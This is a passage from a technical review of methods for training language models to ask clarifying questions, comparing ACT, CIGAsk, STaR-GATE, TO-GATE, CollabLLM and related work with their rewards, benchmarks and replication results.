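ACT gave better final answers in every row, but by very different amounts. On PACIFIC with 50 conversations, it was 13 points better at choosing an action and less than one point better at the final answer. Google's blog post on ACT, Chen and Sun's *Learning to clarify* (2025), highlights a 35.7% relative improvement for this setting. That figure compares Zephyr after ACT with fine-tuned Gemini Pro, a different model. The improvement over fine-tuned Zephyr is about 1%.

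On AmbigSQL, ACT doubled the success rate with 50 conversations, but its lead shrank to 1.3 points with 250. Fine-tuning on all 14,000 training examples reached 63.1, well above any ACT result. Ordinary DPO, which always treated a stronger model's reply as better than a weaker one's, reached 42.6 with 50 conversations, only a point below ACT. The removed details seem to have been easy to spot, since models trained on 250 examples were almost always right about when to ask.

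All the scores for choosing an action on Abg-CoQA are low, perhaps because the labels are unreliable. Agreement between its annotators was only 0.26, compared with 0.62 for PACIFIC. But ACT doesn't need human labels for the actions. Gemini's action labels for PACIFIC matched the human ones 98.5% of the time, and models trained with them did nearly as well as those trained with human labels.

### How much does looking ahead contribute?

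Chen, Sun and colleagues also removed parts of ACT one at a time, using 50 PACIFIC conversations. When they removed the simulated continuation, the model still learned from its own replies, but each label depended on a single reply. Its score for choosing an action fell only from 82.2 to 81.4, but its score for final answers after asking a question fell from 57.2 to 50.1.

Single-reply labels therefore taught the model when to ask almost as well as simulating the rest of the conversation did, provided they rewarded asking in the right places. Simulation mainly helped the model use the answers it got, which is often harder. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models gave the right final answer in only 28% and 18% of ambiguous PACIFIC cases, even after correctly choosing to ask. Some failures came from asking the wrong question, and adding reasoning to the training examples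 didn't solve the problem.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found a similar division. Their method, CIGAsk, uses reinforcement learning and gives the model three rewards. One is for the quality of the final answer. Another measures how much the user's reply *u* to a question raises the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer *y*\*:

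$$\text{gain}=\log P_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid \text{conversation with }u)-\log P_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid \text{conversation without }u).$$

If the reply raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. The third reward depends on whether the request is labeled ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 if it doesn't ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one.

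The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B on PACIFIC. All versions keep the reward for the final answer.

| Additional rewards | Asks about ambiguous requests | Asks about clear requests | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 76.8 |
| Ambiguity label only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 70.0 |
| Information gain only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.3 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 65.7 |

Rewarding only the outcome hardly taught this model to ask clarifying questions. It never asked any in the test before reinforcement learning, and training can't reward questions that the model doesn't produce. Only 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so the model has few chances to be rewarded for asking. Double-turn preferences avoid this problem because every comparison already includes clarifying questions.

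CIGAsk also beat ACT's published PACIFIC score, 70.9 to 68.1, when both used Zephyr. The comparison favors CIGAsk, which trained on about 15,000 examples, while ACT trained on 250 conversations. ACT's 68.1 is also the score for its immediate replies, and its final answers scored 65.7.

Both methods depend on simulated users, whose realism is a separate problem. The simulator's basic competence also matters. When Li, Wu and Meng replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, the trained assistant asked clarifying questions about only 46% of ambiguous requests. That simulator was faithful to the user's intent in only one of eight cases checked. A 7-billion-parameter simulator was faithful in all eight and worked nearly as well as GPT-4o in training.

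ACT's results also bear on whether earlier preference training does harm. Zephyr is a version of Mistral 7B already fine-tuned on UltraChat and preference-trained on UltraFeedback, the datasets Shaikh and colleagues used when they found that DPO made Mistral ask fewer questions. ACT brought Zephyr to 82.2 for choosing an action and plain Mistral to 75.7. If the earlier training had damaged the ability to clarify, plain Mistral should have learned more easily. Zephyr's fine-tuning may explain its advantage, but any harm from preference training was evidently easy to reverse with 50 conversations.

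### Richer rewards and a price for asking

Preference pairs also don't record how much better one response is than the other, so a question that satisfies every user produces the same pair whether the alternative satisfies 90% of them or none. In *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tune on whole simulated conversations and weight each one by its reward. They report better results than with DPO or with fine-tuning on only the best conversations.

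Neither double-turn preferences nor ACT sets an explicit price for the user's time. Under double-turn preferences, a question that satisfies slightly more users wins however tiresome it is. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, add the cost to the reward:

$$R=\text{accuracy}-\alpha\,(\text{number of questions})-\beta\,(\text{words in the final answer}).$$

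Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The assistant can ask, guess or answer several readings at once, and the best choice depends on two penalties, α and β. The prompt states both, so a developer could penalise words heavily in a voice assistant and lightly on a large screen. With prompting alone, models ignored the penalties, while trained models adapted to them, including to values absent from training. The paper, whose main contributors include the lead developer of ACT, criticises both earlier methods for assuming that the assistant should always respond to ambiguity with a question.

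In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) extend the look-ahead to conversations of up to ten turns. They take real requests to a commercial assistant and remove details, so that "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points" might become "Help me work on this article". Before training, another model maps out possible questions and the details each would reveal. Each question then earns a reward for the details it reveals immediately and for how well the conversation tends to go afterwards. A question that reveals nothing scores below the average for that point in the conversation, because it wastes a turn. Unlike ACT, this method can therefore credit an individual good question.

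The trained model obtained missing information on more than 88% of the vague requests without asking too many questions on complete ones. It also improved on AmbigQA, which it wasn't trained on. The requests in this test are much more varied than trivia questions or company accounts. But the simulated user reveals a detail whenever a question matches it, so the test doesn't measure how many questions a person would tolerate.

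## Can models learn to ask informative questions from conversations with themselves?

Whether a question is useful depends on what the asker already knows. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, point out that web text contains plenty of questions but rarely records the gaps in knowledge behind them. A model can't easily learn from it which questions would help. Several groups have therefore had models converse with other models, or with copies of themselves, and trained them on the questions that worked best.

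### Measuring information in bits

In the game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose the object is one of eight animals, all equally likely: elk, fox, hamster, buffalo, chicken, robin, starling or partridge. Entropy measures the asker's uncertainty, which here is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after the answer:

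$$\text{EIG} = H_{\text{before}} - \big(p_{\text{yes}}H_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}H_{\text{no}}\big)$$

"Is it a bird?" splits the animals four and four. Either answer leaves four candidates, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so the question gains 1 bit. "Is it the fox?" has a one-in-eight chance of settling the matter and otherwise leaves seven candidates:

$$\text{EIG} = 3 - \left(\tfrac18\cdot 0 + \tfrac78\log_2 7\right) \approx 0.54 \text{ bits}$$

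Three questions that each halve the list always identify the animal, while guessing the names one by one takes about 4.4 questions on average. Once the asker knows the animal isn't a bird, "Is it a mammal?" provides no new information, because all four remaining animals are mammals.

These figures hold only if the other player always answers correctly. If one answer in ten is wrong, the bird question yields only about 0.53 bits.

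### Preference training on informative questions

The animals come from an experiment in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi, 2024). One model, Llama 2-Chat 7B, played every role: it proposed questions, predicted the answer for each of the eight objects so that a program could calculate the information gain, and answered as the other player. The researchers then trained it with DPO on 55,000 pairs, each with a preferred question that had an information gain of 1 bit and a rejected one that had less than 0.8. As in single-turn preference training, each label compares two messages, but here the label depends on the possible replies to them.

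The preferred and rejected questions were easy to tell apart. Even a question that splits eight objects into groups of two and six provides 0.81 bits of information, as does one that splits four objects into groups of one and three. The rejected questions therefore either ruled nothing out or, at the start of a game, singled out one object.

In tests with GPT-3.5 as the other player, the trained model won 68.9% of games with new objects from familiar categories, up from 56.7%, and its winning games took 5.2 questions instead of 7.1. With celebrities, its winning games also became shorter, but its win rate barely rose. Fine-tuning on good questions alone reduced wins in both cases, so the rejected examples mattered. With lists of 29 objects, the trained model won nine games (31.0%), up from five (17.2%), but there were only 29 games.

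### STaR-GATE: replacing the list with a reference answer

Someone who asks how to prepare for a job interview isn't choosing from a list of eight answers. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, measure a question's usefulness by whether it makes a good answer more probable. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a request and a description of a fictional person, and writes a reference answer tailored to that person.
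2. The questioner, Mistral 7B, receives the request but not the description. It holds ten separate conversations of up to three questions each with a role-player, Mixtral 8x7B, which has the description.
3. The original questioner calculates how probable the reference answer is after each conversation, and the program keeps the best conversation.
4. The current questioner writes its own answer to the request, using the conversation that the program kept.
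5. The researchers retrain the original model on the questions in that conversation and on the answer, but not on the role-player's replies. The retrained model then repeats the process with other requests and people.

If *t* is the request, *g* the reference answer and *s* a conversation, the third step selects

$$s^* = \arg\max_s \log p_{\text{original}}(g \mid t, s).$$

The role-player has no access to the reference answer, so it is less likely to reveal that answer than the simulated users in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with double-turn preferences, which had access to the expected answer.

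After two rounds of training, the model gave answers that GPT-4 preferred to the original model's for 72% of requests. The original model had also asked questions before answering, so the 72% doesn't measure the benefit of asking over guessing. Unlike ACT, STaR-GATE doesn't teach a model when to ask, because its prompt requires a question in every turn and the number of turns is random.

### Better questions or better answers?

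When Andukuri and colleagues trained the model on questions alone, its win rate fell with each round because it lost the ability to answer. For example, one of the fictional people, an astrophysicist named Zara, wanted to prepare for a job interview. Instead of advising her when it was time to answer, the model asked how she planned to highlight her research experience.

Training on GPT-4's reference answers caused a different problem, because those answers drew on each person's full description, including facts that never came up in the conversation. The model learned to make up facts about people. For example, it suggested that Zara rehearse with "your pet python, Nimbus", although her description doesn't mention a snake. Training on the model's own answers avoids this because the model writes them from the conversation alone.

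The 72% win rate seems to depend mostly on this training in how to answer. When the original model answered using the trained model's conversations, it won only 57% of comparisons after two rounds of training and 50% after three. Andukuri and colleagues explain that the original model hadn't learned to use the information the questions drew out. But the result doesn't show how much the questions had improved. The reference answers became more probable with each round of training, but they also became somewhat more probable when the replies came from the wrong person, so some of the information the questions drew out was useful for almost anyone.

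### Learning from bad conversations too

STaR-GATE discards nine of every ten conversations. Dou and Liu (2025), in *TO-GATE*, also use the worst one. They first fine-tune the model on the best conversations, have it hold new ones, and then apply DPO with the best conversation as the preferred example and the worst as the rejected one. They calculate one loss for the sequence of questions, *L*_q, and another for the final answer, *L*_a, and combine them:

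$$L = \frac{L_q + \lambda L_a}{1+\lambda}$$

A larger λ gives more weight to the final answer. After one round, the win rate stayed between 75.6% and 78.7% as λ varied from 1 to 6.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's. Dou and Liu had GPT-4 judge every pair in both orders, because it tends to favour the answer shown first.

| Training | Trained model's answer first | Trained model's answer second | Average |
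|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-GATE | 82.0% | 65.7% | 73.8% |
| DPO without fine-tuning first | 73.7% | 49.0% | 61.3% |
| TO-GATE | 89.9% | 76.3% | 83.2% |

TO-GATE's lead of about nine points is smaller than the effect of swapping the order. TO-GATE lost 5.7 points without the training on questions and 2.1 without the separate treatment of final answers. In the last round, the conversations kept making the reference answers more probable, but the win rate no longer improved to match. A conversation can therefore score better on the training measure without leading to a better answer.

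Both methods also score a conversation as a whole, so a pointless question in a good conversation gets as much credit as the question that made it good.

### Crediting each question

Auzina and colleagues reward each question individually. As in CIGAsk, the reward is the increase in the log probability of the correct answer, but they compute that probability with the model being trained instead of a fixed reference model. With the eight animals, "Is it the fox?" earns 3 bits if the animal is the fox, because the fox's probability rises from 1/8 to 1. If it's another animal, that animal's probability rises only from 1/8 to 1/7, which earns about 0.19 bits. Averaged over the eight animals, the guess earns only 0.54 bits, which is exactly its expected information gain.

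The researchers combine this reward with one for winning and a penalty for taking many turns. They ignore falls in the probability of the right answer because penalising them made training unstable. In principle, a model could therefore earn reward without learning anything overall. If the probability it assigns to the right answer drops from 0.2 to 0.1 and then returns to 0.2, it is rewarded for the recovery.

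The test used 433 secret words and gave the model no list of candidates. After training with the method, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters found 33.7% of the words, compared with 24.4% when the training rewarded only the final result and 13.3% before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than a hundred times larger, found 14.4%. On tasks outside its training, the Qwen3 model scored 11 points higher than the version trained only on final results in a simulated customer-service task, and it also did better on STaR-GATE's requests.

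### Hiding information and asking for it back

Another way to create training conversations is to start with complete information and remove some of it. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) starts with a written profile of someone's taste in films. Gemini sorts the profile's items from general to specific and writes a question for each. A program then deletes the items one at a time, starting with the most specific. At each stage, Gemma 7B learns to ask the question whose answer would restore the item just deleted.

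Because general items such as genre disappear last, the model learns to ask about them first. In tests, it usually moved from genre and decade to directors, and then to humour and special effects. After the model had asked up to ten questions, the researchers compared the profile it had built with the original using ROUGE, which scores word overlap from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.40 before training to 0.68 after. They didn't test whether the fuller profiles led to better film recommendations.

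Pranav M R and colleagues let the model work out its own questions. They remove up to 15 details from a long description of a photograph, turn the rest into an ordinary request for an image, and have Gemini play a user who answers only what the assistant asks. The reward is the share of hidden details that appear in the assistant's final description. When Qwen3 8B could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. Without any questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from asking questions rather than from better guessing. The trained models didn't learn when to stop, though, and when they could choose how many questions to ask, they asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 points less.

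### Does a model need a better teacher?

STaR-GATE uses GPT-4 to write its reference answers, but may not need to. When Llama 3 8B acted as questioner, role-player and writer of the reference answers, it reached a win rate of 65% after one round, compared with 66% when GPT-4 wrote the reference answers.

Results were different on logic puzzles. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a small program that estimates how likely each possibility is and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. In one puzzle, the player has to work out three hidden logic circuits from 18 tests. Before this training, the model solved none of these puzzles. It solved 92% after imitating the program's questions, 50% after imitating a version that asked at random, and none after imitating the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. STaR-GATE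 may avoid this problem partly because it keeps only the best of ten conversations, and partly because useful personal advice doesn't require tracking exactly how likely each possibility is.

In a film-recommendation puzzle, a model that imitated only the program's questions found the user's best film in 8.5% of cases. When it also learned to write down a running estimate of the user's tastes, it succeeded in 34.5%. Li and colleagues also found that training on two of their puzzles didn't help with a third. Auzina and colleagues did find transfer to other tasks, but those tasks more closely resembled the game used in training. The program also needs a complete list of possibilities and exact rules for how users answer, which ordinary requests don't provide.

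### Informative about what?

Expected information gain weights all uncertainty equally. Suppose a user owns one of the eight animals, and the assistant only has to decide whether to recommend an aviary. "Is it a bird?" gains 1 bit and settles the decision. "Does its name contain the letter e?" also splits the animals four and four and gains 1 bit, but each half contains two birds, so the assistant still has an even chance of being wrong.

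Pranav M R and colleagues avoid this by valuing a question only for how much its answer improves the result. If *h* is the conversation so far, *o* the user's reply to question *a*, and *U*(*y*) the value of result *y* to the user, then

$$V(a\mid h)=\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h,a,o]\Big]-\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h].$$

If a right recommendation is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the bird question has a value of 0.5 and the spelling question a value of 0. In training, though, the researchers reward every hidden detail equally, so in the furniture-catalogue example, a question about the food would get the same reward as one about the table. They also scored the results with details weighted by importance and found almost no difference, but a language model had set those weights from the image description, without being told what the image was for.

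Using reference answers can also reward irrelevant questions. GPT-4 advised Zara to expect surprises in the interview, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving". A question about her letters would make that sentence more probable and so count as useful, even though the letters have no bearing on the interview.

None of these measures includes the effort of answering. STaR-GATE's trained model opened by asking Zara about her professional background, her industry, her strengths and weaknesses, and what attracted her to the employer, all in one turn. Answering took the role-player no effort. In simulations by Pranav M R and colleagues, training made each question 22 to 37 words longer and each answer 7 to 10 words longer. The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who might stop answering at any point, but it did no better with such users than the version trained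 with patient ones.

### When both speakers share an assumption

Conversations between similar models can hide misunderstandings. If the questioner and the role-player both interpret "football" as soccer, their conversation will run smoothly and the training will reward it. In Mazzaccara and colleagues' experiment, the same model asks the questions and predicts the answers, so an error about an animal also distorts the calculated information gain. In STaR-GATE, GPT-4 invents the people, writes the reference answers and judges the results, so any need it misses will be absent from all three.

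The evidence that models adapt to their training partners is mixed. STaR-GATE's best win rate fell from 72% to 65% when Mistral 7B replaced Mixtral as the role-player, and to 62% with Gemma 7B, but this may be because these models are worse at playing a person. When Auzina and colleagues replaced their simulated user with two much larger models, their trained model still won 31% and 38% of its games, compared with 36% against the original.

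Montazeralghaem and colleagues trained the simulated user on the same set of questions as the questioner. This raised the scores of even an untrained questioner, because the simulated user became better at finding the answers in the profile. People have no such training, and they may not have a ready answer to every question about their tastes. These methods therefore need separate tests with people, and only Pranav M R and colleagues' method has had one, with 76 participants.

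## Does rewarding simulated collaboration make better collaborators?

When an assistant helps someone write an article, the best next reply is often a draft, revision or suggestion rather than a question. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) presents a method from Stanford and Microsoft that scores every kind of reply by how the conversation goes afterwards. Double-turn preferences apply the same idea to a single clarifying question about a short fact, and CollabLLM extends it to longer conversations about writing, coding and mathematics.

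### Scoring a reply by its simulated futures

To create training data, the method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini plays a user who wants a particular result, such as a finished article that only the simulated user can see. Its prompt tells it to start with vague requests, make little effort and sometimes make mistakes.
2. At each turn, the assistant writes several candidate replies.
3. For each candidate, the program simulates up to *w* further turns. It does this three times, because the conversation could continue in different ways.
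4. The program scores each simulated conversation. The average is the candidate's multiturn-aware reward.
5. The candidate with the highest reward becomes the preferred reply and a lower-scoring one becomes the rejected reply. The conversation then continues from the preferred one.

If *h* is the conversation so far, *m* the candidate reply, *g* the user's goal and *f* the turns that follow, the reward is

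$$\mathrm{MR}(m\mid h,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(f\mid h,m)}\big[R^*(h,m,f\mid g)\big].$$

The score *R*\* of a whole conversation *t* has three parts:

$$R^*(t\mid g)\simeq \underbrace{S(\text{result of } t,\;y_g)}_{\text{task success}}\;-\;\underbrace{\min[\lambda\cdot\text{tokens}(t),\,1]}_{\text{length penalty}}\;+\;\underbrace{R_{\text{LLM}}(t)}_{\text{interactivity}}$$

Task success compares the final result with a reference *y*_g, for example by checking whether a maths answer is correct. The length penalty represents the user's effort in reading and writing. For coding and maths, it rises by λ = 0.0005 per token, reaching its maximum of 1 at 2,000 tokens. A language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

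As printed, the formula gives success and interactivity equal weight. A maths conversation that fails but gets full marks for interactivity receives the same reward as an equally long one that succeeds but gets none. The judge's instructions also reserve the top mark for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". Asking questions therefore raises the reward directly, as well as through the better results it leads to.

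### A request to tokenize a text file

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a Python function that uses the NLTK library to tokenize a text file (split it into words). Llama 3.1 8B writes the function immediately, but its code also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. The simulated user later objects, but the final code still fails. CollabLLM instead asks which tokenizer the user wants and how to handle errors, and its final code passes every test.

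Wu and colleagues scored the two opening replies in several ways. A helpfulness judge rated the code higher, though it was based on assumptions, because it looked more complete. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The multiturn-aware reward was clearly higher for the question, especially with two or three further turns.

The full formula also scored the question slightly higher when applied to the opening replies alone, because it rewards brevity and engagement. The preference was much stronger when the score included the simulated turns that followed.

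### Results on three tasks

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in four ways: supervised fine-tuning, offline DPO on ready-made conversations, and online DPO or PPO on conversations that the model held during training. The table compares the online DPO model, which the paper uses for its headline figures, with the original model, with and without a prompt that encourages questions. BLEU measures how closely the wording of the final document matches the original article.

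| Task and measure | Original model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM, online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document editing, BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding, programs that pass | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths, correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Document editing, interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Coding, interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths, interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

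The paper reports that task scores rose by 18.5% on average, the mean of three relative gains over the prompted model: 5.1% for documents, 18.2% for coding and 32.0% for maths. Maths had the largest relative gain, but this was only eight more correct answers on 200 problems, a difference that chance could easily produce. All four trained versions beat the prompted model on all three tasks, which supports a real improvement, though the four versions are closely related.

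The reported 46.3% average gain in interactivity is slightly too high. For maths, the paper compares CollabLLM's score with the original model's 44.0 instead of the prompted model's 46.0, and correcting this lowers the average gain to about 44%. More importantly, judged interactivity is part of the training reward, so a large rise shows mainly that the training worked as intended and is weak evidence that users were better off. The reward also encouraged shorter conversations, which became about 13% shorter.

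### The same reward with and without looking ahead

Wu and colleagues also trained document-editing assistants on six rewards. Three were based only on the immediate reply: a judge's rating of its helpfulness, its task score, and its task score combined with the length penalty and interactivity. The other three applied the full formula to conversations with one, two or three further turns. The rewards that included further turns consistently led to better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity. Including more turns generally helped, but Wu and colleagues settled on two to limit computation.

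This experiment tests the causal claim more directly than the studies of preference training described earlier. The third immediate reward uses the same formula with a window of zero. The starting model, task and reward components stay the same, and only the amount of conversation that is scored changes. Both versions reward interactivity, so that reward can't by itself explain the difference. The result is good evidence that scoring replies in isolation can train a worse collaborator than scoring them by the conversation that follows.

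The experiment doesn't show that human preference labels have this effect, because human raters, unlike a program that scores the immediate reply, can imagine how the conversation would continue. It also started from a finished assistant, so it can't show how that assistant acquired its habits. Finally, it measured documents and engagement rather than how often the assistant asked clarifying questions, so part of the gain may come from better drafts.

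Another limitation is that training and testing used the same kind of simulated user. A longer window gives the assistant more practice with that simulator, and some of what it learns may not apply to people.

### Is success at the task enough?

The experiment didn't test a reward based only on task success over simulated future turns. Without that test, we can't tell whether CollabLLM learned to collaborate because collaboration produced better results or because the judge rewarded it directly.

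*CollabBench* (2026) suggests that the reward matters, at least in games. It trained Qwen2.5 7B to do household tasks and cook in a kitchen game with simulated partners of different personalities. One reward was for success over the whole game. Another, given at each step, was for sending messages and for being helpful, trustworthy and empathetic, as judged by a language model. With both rewards, game performance improved by 19.5% on average and the judged social qualities by 24.4%.

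Without the social reward, the model still became more efficient in the household tasks, but it gradually stopped communicating and played as if it were alone. Participants in a 15-person study described this version as efficient but cold. Rewarding the final outcome of a long interaction therefore doesn't automatically teach a model to talk to its partner. It is less clear whether this holds for clarifying questions, because both players in these games already know the goal, while an assistant may have to ask for it.

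Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, studied how to share credit between turns. They built eight environments with simulated users, including travel booking and a game in which the assistant guesses what the user is thinking of. If the assistant asks two questions that narrow the possibilities and then guesses correctly, each question gets a reward of 0 and the guess gets 1. When they credited each turn with only its own reward, training collapsed, which they attribute to useful turns like those questions earning nothing. Training worked when every turn in a conversation received equal credit.

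It worked better still when the score for the whole conversation gave more weight to early progress:

$$R=\sum_{j=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-1}r_j,$$

where *r*_j is the reward at turn *j* and γ is a discount factor. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 0.565 with this score, compared with 0.508 when the researchers simply added up the rewards. The 4-billion-parameter version rose from 0.293 before training to 0.527, above GPT-4o's 0.445. Part of that rise may come from an earlier step in which the models imitated GPT-4o's conversations.

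The smaller model improved only from 1.74 to 1.81 in the environment most relevant to clarification, which tests whether a model can uncover the intent behind a vague request. Training did not include this environment, so the result suggests that skills from the other tasks transferred poorly, though the model already did well before training.

Qian and colleagues also tested the trained models with people, but only in two guessing games. The models scored higher with people than with GPT-4o as the user, because people gave fuller hints than "yes" or "no". The choice of simulated user can change the results even more. *MIMESIS* (2026) retested agents trained with UserRL. They scored 45.2 for persuading the user when GPT-5.6 played the user, 8.7 with Kimi K3 and zero with Claude Opus 5.

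*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) assigns credit differently, using a second model during training to score each step with information that the assistant doesn't have. On programming and web-design tasks, this raised success and win rates by six percentage points over other multi-turn training methods.

### More questions about clear requests too

Wu and colleagues examined whether CollabLLM's behavior transfers by testing the coding-trained version on Abg-CoQA, the set of questions about short passages that ACT also used. The table shows how often each model chose the right action.

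| Model | Asks about ambiguous questions | Answers clear questions | Average of the two | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% | 55.5% | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 90.4% | 53.3% | 53.3 |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% | 62.6% | 55.1 |

CollabLLM asked for clarification on far more of the ambiguous questions, even though its training had involved only code. But it also did so on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 10% for the original Llama and 4% for GPT-4o. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for asking and answering, was slightly below GPT-4o's.

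Whether this is an improvement depends on how common ambiguous questions are. If asking about a clear question is as bad as failing to ask about an ambiguous one, CollabLLM does better than GPT-4o only when more than 38% of questions are ambiguous. If 10 in every 100 were ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask for clarification on about five of those and about 25 clear ones, while GPT-4o would ask about one or two ambiguous questions and four clear ones. The unreliable labels in Abg-CoQA make these figures uncertain, and the test doesn't measure whether the clarifying questions led to better answers.

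In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored CollabLLM's final answers to 400 ambiguous and 400 clear factual questions, with a simulated user to reply if it asked for clarification. Its F1 score was 19.7 out of 100, compared with 17.4 for the original Llama. This is evidence of some transfer, but the gain is small.

### Writing with 201 people

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each participant worked with the original Llama, the prompted version or CollabLLM, without knowing which. They exchanged at least eight messages with it, rating the interaction every three turns and the document at the end.

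The paper reports that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time users spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. The satisfaction figure equals the gap in percentage points between the shares of users who rated their document "very good", which were 56.9% with CollabLLM and 39.3% with the original model. The shares who rated it at least "good" were much closer, at 91.4% and 88.5%. Users also spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the prompted model, which some participants found repetitive.

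Participants' comments fit the intended change in behaviour. One complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another said CollabLLM raised things they had never thought of. But one user had to repeat information to CollabLLM.

These results show that people liked the trained assistant in a setting that suited it. Participants were told to answer the assistant's questions and not to paste in all their notes at once. The eight-message minimum also removed much of the advantage of an assistant that could finish sooner. The study tested only writing, with models of 8 billion parameters, and not coding or maths, where a wrong assumption can break the result.

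It also didn't include an assistant trained on immediate rewards. It therefore shows that CollabLLM's training as a whole helped, but not that looking ahead was the reason.

### Attempts to repeat the gains

Two other groups have since tested the method on document editing and got much weaker results. Kim and colleagues tested CollabLLM itself on 50 articles. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used the official code to train a different model, Gemma 3 4B, with DPO on ready-made conversations.

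| Test | BLEU, untrained | BLEU, CollabLLM | Interactivity, untrained | Interactivity, CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 32.2 | 36.8 | 46 | 92 |
| Kim and colleagues | 23.9 | 21.4 | 46 | 48 |
| Wang, Yuan and colleagues | 32.2 | 33.1 | – | – |

Kim and colleagues calculated BLEU differently, so their scores are comparable only with each other. Their small sample and different judge may also explain some of the disagreement. Wang, Yuan and colleagues found no gain in maths either, with accuracy at 82.3% before and after training. Their test was evidently much easier than the original, on which the untrained model scored 11.0%. Both groups were promoting their own methods, but their results still cast doubt on how reliably CollabLLM's gains carry over to other models and tests.

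Wang, Yuan and colleagues also compared training on fixed conversation histories with training in live simulated conversations. Live conversations raised maths accuracy from 85.0% to 89.3%, but lowered the BLEU score for documents from 33.8 to 26.1. After they retrained the simulated user, the scores rose to 91.5% and 34.6. They say this retraining aligned the simulator with human behaviour, but the conversations they used came from a larger language model. Training in simulated conversations can therefore make an assistant worse if the simulated user gives poor feedback.

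Kim and colleagues suggest that CollabLLM might also struggle because users can't always answer its questions. Someone who wants a poem with "a unique tone" may not know which tone until they see examples. Their simulated users begin with broad wishes and discover more specific ones when the assistant mentions or demonstrates them. In creative writing, CollabLLM scored 37.3 out of 100 for uncovering these wishes, about the same as the original Llama's 38.2. A version trained to offer options as well as refine drafts scored 42.4. In their own study with 75 people, 84% of those who used a model trained this way rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model, a difference of one person in groups of about 25.

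The closest repeat of the original user study also gave a mixed result. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on judges' scores for whole simulated conversations, then tested it on similar writing tasks with 283 people. When a language model had simply role-played the user in training, as in CollabLLM, participants preferred the trained assistant's replies 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, they preferred the trained assistant's replies 58.1% of the time.

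The model, the reward and the way participants judged the assistants all differed from CollabLLM's. At every turn, participants saw two replies side by side and chose one before the conversation continued. An assistant that asked a useful question could therefore lose the comparison before the participant had seen why the question was useful.

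## Can training restore performance when instructions arrive in pieces?

The sharded test offers a clearer training target than CollabLLM's reward, which relies partly on a judge's opinion. A model that can solve a problem given in a single message should also be able to solve it after receiving the same information in pieces. Several groups have trained models to do this, often using the model's own single-message answers as the standard.

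### A model as its own teacher

The method in *Found in Conversation*, from Stanford, has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to hold back until it has the details:

1. The researchers cut school maths problems into shards, avoiding the problems used in the test.
2. For each turn before the last, GPT-4o-mini writes a short reply that puts off answering. Early replies are general. Later ones may ask for a specific detail, provided that a judge model confirms the detail is missing and needed.
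3. For the last turn, the model learns from a correct answer that it wrote itself when it had all the shards in one message.

The second stage is self-distillation:

1. The model in training, called the student, goes through a sharded conversation and writes its own replies until the last shard arrives.
2. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, gets the same shards in one message and writes an answer.
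3. Both models then go through that answer token by token. At each point, each gives its probabilities for the next token, the teacher after the single message and the student after the conversation.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If the answer has *n* tokens, and *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token *i*, the loss is

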